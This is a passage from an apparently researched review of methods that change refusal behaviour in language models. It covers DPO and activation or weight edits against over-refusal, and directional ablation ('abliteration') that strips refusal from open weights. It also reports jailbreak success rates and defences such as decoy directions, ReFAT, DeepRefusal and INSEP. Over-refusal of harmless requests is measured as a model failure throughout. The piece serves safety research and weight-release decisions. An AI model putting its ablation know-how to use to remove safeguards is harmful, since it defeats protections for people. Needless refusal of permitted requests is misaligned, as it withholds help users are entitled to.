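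DPO reduced over-refusal in Llama partly by weakening proper refusal. After DPO, Llama answered 99.5% of harmless requests, up from 90.8%, but also complied with 58.5% of harmful ones, up from 31.8%. In Gemma, DPO raised the share of harmless requests answered from 63.4% to 84.7%, and harmful compliance from 27.3% to 34.1%. Only Qwen answered more harmless requests and complied with fewer harmful ones after DPO. HeadEdit had smaller effects on harmless requests, raising the share answered to 93.1% in Llama and 69.5% in Gemma, but it did not change the rate of harmful compliance in any of the three models.

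HeadEdit preserved proper refusal partly because the researchers only chose settings that did not reduce refusal of harmful requests on a separate set of prompts. They say they selected DPO's settings by the same objective, but DPO's protection of refusal did not carry over to the test prompts in Gemma and Llama.

He and colleagues also tested Qwen's general abilities on GPQA Diamond and on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. HeadEdit changed four of the six scores by no more than 1.1%. The other two changed more under the edit for sycophancy, which lowered the MATH-500 score by 5.2% and raised the GPQA Diamond score by 3.8%. The drop in mathematics is surprisingly large for an edit that affects only the first token of an answer. These tests compared HeadEdit only with other steering methods, so they don't show whether DPO would have preserved these abilities better.

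### How much of DPO's change HeadEdit predicts

HeadEdit and DPO changed the logits in different ways. The space of logit changes that HeadEdit can make contained only 6.9% of the squared norm of DPO's changes in Qwen and 11.8% in Gemma. The cosine similarity between the two methods' changes was 0.19 in Qwen and 0.29 in Gemma.

However, the original model's activations along HeadEdit's directions helped to predict how DPO would change the logits. He and colleagues fitted a linear map from the eight numbers in $V^{\top}h$ for each prompt to DPO's logit changes. On new prompts, the map explained 57.0% of the variance in these changes for Qwen and 43.4% for Gemma. For the ten tokens the original model rated most likely, it explained 88.1% and 71.0%.

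These results are compatible because the fitted map can turn the eight numbers into any pattern of logits, whereas HeadEdit must send them through the model's own output matrix. Both methods seem to respond to similar features of a prompt but correct the output differently. It is less clear how much HeadEdit's particular directions matter, because eight random directions might also predict part of DPO's changes. In a separate test of whether a task needed a tool, HeadEdit's directions scored 0.810 and random directions scored 0.711, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

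Combining the two corrections may achieve more than either alone if they differ. Adding HeadEdit to the DPO models improved accuracy in six of the nine cases, including all three for tool use. In Gemma, accuracy on the sycophancy test rose from 31.5% to 38.9%. But in Qwen, the combination raised compliance with harmful requests from 25.0% to 38.6%. The edit's strength had suited the original model, but DPO had already made some of the same correction.

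### DPO has off-target effects too

DPO can weaken refusal even when its training pairs are not about refusing. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, trained four models with DPO on 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions. After training, the models matched 69% to 78% of the judgements in held-out examples. Attacks from the HarmBench test set succeeded against Qwen3 8B 26.2% of the time before training and 37.6% after. The success rate also rose in the other three models.

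Li and colleagues trained the same models on the same judgements with a different method, ReSO, which adjusts the weights until actions that people judge alike have similar activations. It does not train the model's responses. In Qwen3 8B, the attacks succeeded only 14.7% of the time after ReSO, though the model refused more harmless requests. ReSO is a form of training, so its success is little evidence about deleting directions. But the experiment shows that preference training can teach the intended answers while damaging a nearby behaviour, a fault that researchers also look for in edits.

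### Subtracting two fine-tuned models

An edit can also get its direction from training. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2026) fine-tune a model twice on a small, narrow set of examples. One copy learns from responses that show a behaviour and the other from responses that show its opposite. As with persona vectors, the responses come from opposing instructions, but the instructions themselves do not appear in the training text. If the two copies have weights $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$, the edit to the original weights $\theta_0$ is

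$$\theta'=\theta_0+k\,(\theta^+-\theta^-),$$

with a negative $k$ to weaken the behaviour. Like a difference in means, the subtraction cancels whatever the two sides share, such as the length or style of the training answers. The result is a direction in the space of weights, and it can change every layer.

For sycophancy, the weight edit carried over to unfamiliar prompts better than activation steering did. Fierro and Roger tested on questions that were less like the training examples than those in earlier work. On these questions, persona vectors had a surprisingly weak effect and often changed only the tone of an answer, while the weight edit was better at changing what the answer said. The weight edit could also change the behaviour further before general abilities declined.

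A second experiment used an edit to counter a side effect of fine-tuning. The training problems asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the user always suggested the right answer. A model trained on them learned to trust the user, which hurt its performance on test problems where the user was always wrong. Subtracting the sycophancy direction from the trained model reduced this side effect while preserving its gains on the task.

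The same work also tested ways to strengthen refusal. The researchers fine-tuned a model never to refuse mathematics questions, then asked it harmful questions written in the same style. Mixing some refusals into the training data restored refusal surprisingly well. The weight edit also worked, but activation steering built from the same refusals did not. This agrees with Guan and colleagues' finding that steering with a simple vector is a poor way to strengthen refusal.

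The fine-tuned copies were trained on example answers instead of preference pairs, so these experiments don't compare the edit with DPO. The checks for side effects also relied on narrow multiple-choice questions, and Dang and Ngo found that such tests can miss extensive changes in a model's prose.

### The nearest comparison with full RLHF

Almost all of these experiments use DPO as the preference training method. No published experiment appears to compare full RLHF with editing an activation direction using the same preference data.

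The closest experiment to this comparison compares RLHF with an edit to a model's weights. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train one copy of a model on preferences for helpful answers and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. They took the difference between the two copies' weights, repeated the process for harmlessness, and added both differences to the starting model. They compared the result with Safe-RLHF and Reward Soup, which train with reward models and PPO.

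The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, including those for a simple form of DPO that prioritises harmlessness. GPT-4o rated helpfulness and harmlessness. The last two columns give the percentage of harmless factual questions the model refused and the training time on eight processors.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2 | 19 |
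| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9 | 31 |
| DPO | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Weight subtraction | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1 | 4 |

Weight subtraction caused about half as much over-refusal as the two RLHF methods, but it also produced a less harmless model. It may have reduced over-refusal by making the model less cautious overall, so these figures don't show that weight subtraction is more precise.

Another result from the same study suggests that DPO is a poor substitute for RLHF. When Liang and colleagues repeated their subtraction using copies trained with PPO, the share of harmless questions refused rose from 10.1% to 69.8%. The PPO version was also unstable. Across three random seeds, the helpfulness differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 with DPO but only 0.257 with PPO, although the change in each PPO copy's weights was fairly similar from run to run. If PPO moves both copies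 in roughly the same direction whatever the labels, subtracting them would remove most of the shared movement and leave mainly noise.

### Whether the change survives further training

People often fine-tune open-weight models after downloading them. To see how this changes the effects of DPO and steering, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They did not repeat DPO afterwards, and they applied the original steering to the new weights.

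The success rate of AIM against the DPO models rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. That looks as if fine-tuning had destroyed most of DPO's benefit, but the models without DPO also became less safe, and their rate rose from 41.1% to 73.5%. DPO's advantage over the original models therefore shrank from 38.4 to 29.9 percentage points. The average also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Original, before | Original, after | DPO, before | DPO, after |
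|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 83.3 | 84.9 | 1.3 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.3 | 96.2 | 6.7 | 86.9 |

Llama kept nearly all of DPO's protection after fine-tuning. In the larger Qwen model, fine-tuning made the AIM jailbreak prompt succeed almost every time, with or without DPO. The loss of DPO's own effect is clearest in the smaller Qwen model, because fine-tuning hardly changed the version without DPO.

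Flow steering was no more dependable. The rate under AIM rose from 30.8% to 60.2%, and the outcome depended heavily on the layer. In Llama, steering at layer 16 allowed 15.3% of attacks to succeed before fine-tuning and 9.9% after it. With steering at layer 8, the success rate rose from 7.7% to 71.2%.

Reading activations recovered most of the jailbreak resistance lost with DPO. Guan and colleagues passed the fine-tuned 14B model's responses through a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, and used a probe on the larger model's activations to flag harmful responses. Replacing flagged responses with refusals cut the average success rate of the two jailbreaks from 50.0% to 4.2% but raised over-refusal from 10.8% to 12.4%.

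Edits written into the weights can also lose their effect. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit removed refusal, and another made answers shorter by amplifying a direction for brevity. They then trained the edited models further, using either supervised fine-tuning or RLHF with PPO. The table shows the averages.

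| Measure | Original | Edited | After fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, % | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 |
| Length of brief answers, tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

To measure how much of an edit's effect survived, Glass and colleagues calculated

$$\mathcal P=\frac{R_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{trained}}}{R_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{edited}}},$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate. A value of 1 means that the whole effect remains, and 0 means that the model is back where it started. The average for refusal was 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning, so the edit lost 69% of its effect, even though only about 0.1% of the training examples contained a refusal. After RLHF it lost just 2%. The two kinds of training used different data, and RLHF gave the models a much weaker signal to refuse, so this doesn't mean that RLHF is gentler on edits in general.

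The brevity edit lasted better than the refusal edit, keeping 73% of its effect on average after supervised fine-tuning. The three Llama models stayed as brief as they were before fine-tuning or became briefer, while the other two models lost most or all of the effect. The training data contained few examples that directly encouraged longer answers, which may explain the difference between the two edits.

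Further training reversed at most 0.79% of any edit to the weights, even where refusal returned. The edited matrices had not simply gone back to writing along the old direction, so the models must have come to refuse in some other way. Glass and colleagues suspect that deleting the same direction again would no longer work, but they did not test this.

A developer who edits a model to reduce over-refusal therefore can't check that the edit still works by inspecting the weights, and has to measure the behaviour again after every round of training. It is unknown whether a change made with DPO would have lasted longer, because Glass and colleagues had no models that had been preference-trained to the same behaviour.

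## Training that makes refusal harder to remove

Glass and colleagues found that further training can bring refusal back after an edit. A developer can also prepare the model before release so that an edit removes less of its refusal. Deleting a direction stops refusals only if the model depends on that direction to refuse and the difference in means estimates it correctly. Some defences reduce the dependence, and others make the estimate less accurate. Several work well against one standard edit but much less well against someone who keeps trying.

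### Longer and more varied refusals

Chat models tend to refuse in short stock phrases such as "I cannot provide". Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggest that this uniformity concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines to help, and explains the ethical reason. They fine-tuned three small chat models on these refusals and on 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers.

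The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each model refused before and after weight orthogonalisation. The researchers computed a new direction for each retrained model, so the edit did not rely on an outdated one.

| Model | Original, before edit | Original, after edit | Longer refusals, before edit | Longer refusals, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
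| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

The edit lowered refusal by 78 to 80 percentage points in the original models, but by no more than 9.1 points in the retrained ones. It also did more damage to two of the retrained models, lowering their MMLU scores by about 5 points. Some of the apparent refusals may be nonsense caused by this damage. About 11% of the edited Llama model's responses were incoherent, and a judge that only sorts responses into safe and unsafe can count those as refusals.

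Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the result to the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, which the edit reduced less in the retrained models. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because after the edit the original Llama 2 still had the larger distance (83.3, compared with 61.0 in the retrained model) but refused far less. The experiment had no comparison model trained on the same prompts with short refusals, so the extra safety training may account for part of the benefit.

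Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a more controlled test. Labunets trained models to refuse harmless chemistry questions and varied how many different first words the refusals used. To measure how widely the resulting changes in activations spread over different directions, Labunets used the stable rank,

$$\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of changes, largest first. With singular values of 10, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 1.02, and the leading direction contains 98% of the squared size of the changes. With three equal values the stable rank is 3, and the leading direction contains only a third.

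More varied refusal openings raised the stable rank and made deleting one direction less effective, even when the models had refused equally often before the deletion. This makes sense if safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, because one signal is enough to produce refusals that always open the same way.

### Training while the direction is missing

Another defence trains the model to refuse even when its refusal direction is deleted. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues introduced an early version, called ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024). They had found that jailbreak prompts work by suppressing this direction, so deleting it imitates many jailbreaks at once with little compute. According to Young, ReFAT lowered the success rate of ablation on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%.

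Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, make the deletion random. In their method, DeepRefusal, the activation at layer $l$ and token $t$ becomes

$$x'=x-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\hat r^{\top}x.$$

$Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is 0.5, the direction is missing from a given layer and token a quarter of the time. Since the target response is still a refusal, the loss falls only if the model learns to refuse using what remains of its activations. As in Qi and colleagues' training, some responses also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

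DeepRefusal computes the refusal direction once, before training, because directions recomputed during training were unstable. The model therefore learns to refuse without its original refusal direction, but it could come to depend on a new one. Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal cut attack success by about 95% across four model families. That figure covers six kinds of attack, including jailbreak prompts, so it does not measure protection against ablation alone.

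### Decoy directions

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the way the model refuses largely alone and mislead the estimate of the direction instead. Their defence is a small edit to finished weights, so it needs no retraining. It takes over a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each of these neurons measures the amount $a$ of the refusal direction in an activation and adds

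$$s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u$$

to the residual stream, where $u$ is a decoy direction perpendicular to refusal and the positive numbers $s$ and $\beta$ set the strength. The output grows roughly with the square of $a$ when $a$ is positive and is much smaller when $a$ is negative. Harmful prompts therefore receive a much larger push along $u$ than harmless ones.

Suppose the first coordinate tracks refusal, and the average activation is (2, 0) for harmful prompts and (0, 0) for harmless ones. The difference in means points along the first coordinate, and deleting that direction removes refusal. If the decoy neurons add 10 to the second coordinate on harmful prompts, the difference becomes (2, 10), which points mostly along the decoy coordinate. Deleting this new direction from a refusal signal of (2, 0) leaves (1.92, −0.38), so almost all of the refusal signal remains.

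Muhamed and colleagues prove that a strong enough decoy keeps the overlap between the deleted direction and refusal small (about 0.2 in the example). But a small overlap does not guarantee that refusal survives. If an activation of (2, 10) contains both the refusal signal and the decoy, the same deletion removes both.

This may be why decoys in random perpendicular directions did little for Llama 3 8B. Directional ablation made the unprotected model comply with 85.1% of harmful requests, and the random decoys lowered this only to 72.3%. When the researchers adjusted the decoys by gradient descent against a simulated ablation, the rate fell to 1.8%. The protection worked less well against an automated search that tried 200 weight edits. The most successful edit made the unprotected model comply with 88.7% of requests and the protected one with 18%.

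Preparing one set of decoys takes about two minutes on a single processor. The decoys slightly increased over-refusal. Llama answered 91.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts with them, down from 94.8% without them. Muhamed and colleagues raised the share to 99.2% by deleting an over-refusal direction, much as Wang, Hu and colleagues had done.

In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) also tries to hide the direction. The method replaces activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes, or aliases, and corrects the later matrices that take them as input. After abliteration, the protected Llama 3 8B scored only 2.16 points higher on refusal than the unprotected one. The protected Gemma 2 9B scored 14.70 points higher, but its other abilities declined more than Llama's.

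### Defences under repeated attempts

Muhamed and colleagues compared their decoys with several trained defences on Llama 3 8B. The table includes ReFAT and two methods, RepBend and Circuit Breakers, that train the model to change its internal representations of harmful content. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, and the last shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered before any edit.

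| Defence | Standard ablation | Automated search | Repeated attempts, worst case | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 | 91.6 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |

Each of the four defences let through more than half of the harmful requests under more persistent attacks, though all four look strong against one standard ablation. The 65% figure for decoys comes from a version with more varied decoys, designed to withstand several deletions. ReFAT gave almost no protection against the automated search, even though it had made the model refuse many harmless prompts.

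Repeated attempts to remove refusal do degrade the model. By the last attempt, the model with decoys scored 5.82 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 7.89 for the original Llama.

A defence can also appear to work because it has damaged the model. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tested seven defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and scored each protected model as

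$$(1-H)\times\min(c,\,d,\,1-o)\times\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\Big).$$

$H$ is the average harm score under five kinds of attack, $c$ is the share of coherent responses, $d$ is the share that address the question, and $o$ is the over-refusal rate. In Qwen2.5 7B, Truong's aliases reduced $H$ to about 0.06, but only 53% of responses addressed the question, and MMLU accuracy fell from 78.2% to 66.3%. The resulting score was about 0.42, below the undefended model's 0.47.

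Six of the seven defences scored below the undefended model on at least one of the eight models, and ReFAT did so on five. The exception was INSEP, the researchers' own method. INSEP trains the model to make harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference-in-means direction. If $p$ is an activation's component along that direction, training reduces

$$\frac{(\bar p_{\text{harmful}}-\bar p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}})+\mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}.$$

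If both variances are 1, narrowing the gap between the averages from 4 to 1 lowers this ratio from 8 to 0.5. The difference in means then gives little information about refusal. Other terms in the loss preserve the model's refusals and its ordinary answers, so refusal has to depend on something that deleting this direction does not remove.

INSEP averaged 0.80 over the eight models, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for no defence. It needs an independent test, particularly because Brugere and colleagues did not try edits tailored to the protected model. They also did not test longer refusals, DeepRefusal or decoys, so no published study compares all of these methods.

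### Five pairs of older and newer models

If ordinary safety training were becoming more robust, refusal should be harder to remove from newer models. In November 2026 Young tested this on five pairs of releases. He applied several direction-based edits to each model, and an optimisation-based edit that adjusts the weight matrices without first estimating a direction. Every edit came from a search of 100 trials with the same limit on first-token KL divergence. He then used WildGuard to count refusals on the 972 held-out prompts.

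The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. The direction-based figures are averages over three methods, or four for the last pair.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | Direction-based edits | Optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
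| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based edits, the newer model in each pair kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than its predecessor. After the optimisation-based edit, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. The OLMo pair alone would suggest that newer models resist direction-based removal, but the Mistral pair alone would suggest that they don't.

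How often the models refused before editing also matters. The newer Mistral model refused 17.9 points more than the older one before editing and slightly less afterwards, so the edits removed more refusal from the newer model. In the larger Qwen pair, the gap in refusal was no bigger after direction-based edits than before.

The Gemma result depends on the test prompts. The direction-based gap was +49.3 points on Young's set of 200 requests for malicious code and −6.8 points on the public prompt sets.

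Olmo 3.1 is the best candidate for real resistance. It refused about as often as OLMo 2 before editing and much more often after direction-based edits. Its layers normalise their output, which can weaken such edits, but OLMo 2 has the same design. When Young corrected one of the edits for the normalisation, the gap between the two models fell only from 61.4 to 57.0 points. More varied refusal openings, as in Labunets's experiment, might explain the gap, but Young did not measure how widely refusal spreads in these models. The resistance did not extend to the optimisation-based edit.

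Most of the other differences could be chance, because Young ran each search on the larger models only once. When he repeated the searches on the two small Qwen models, the results had a standard deviation of about 9.2 points between runs. A difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of $9.2\sqrt2$, or 13 points, so chance could often produce a gap of 20. With a second random seed, the gap between the two small models after the optimisation-based edit fell from 14.2 points to zero.

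Averaging three methods reduces the standard deviation to about 7.5 points, so the OLMo gap is much larger than chance would normally produce. But this assumes that larger models vary as much between runs as the small ones, and that the variation is the same at every refusal rate. When Young let the variation depend on the refusal rate, the OLMo gap after direction-based edits was the only one in the table that chance could not easily explain.

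The amount of refusal left after editing also depends on the limits on the search for edits. Olmo 3.1 still refused 10.8% of the harmful prompts after the most effective of Young's edits, but a version someone else had already published refused only 0.7%. That version's average benchmark score was within a point of the original model's.

### Relying on refusal in released weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, monitor use and withdraw access. But once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't ensure that every copy receives a safety update. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit that found more than 8,600 models with modified safety behaviour in public repositories, so users can download an edited model instead of making one themselves.

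Models edited to remove refusal probably keep most of their abilities as agents. Across 42 of Young's edited models, average scores on knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding changed by only −4.2 to +0.9 points, but these tests did not measure performance as an agent.

Defences can still make removal slower, less complete or more damaging to the model, and decoys are easy enough for a hosting site to add before it distributes a model. But a developer can't treat refusal as a lasting safeguard in weights that anyone can change. Developers should decide whether to release the weights based on what the model could help people do if it never refused.
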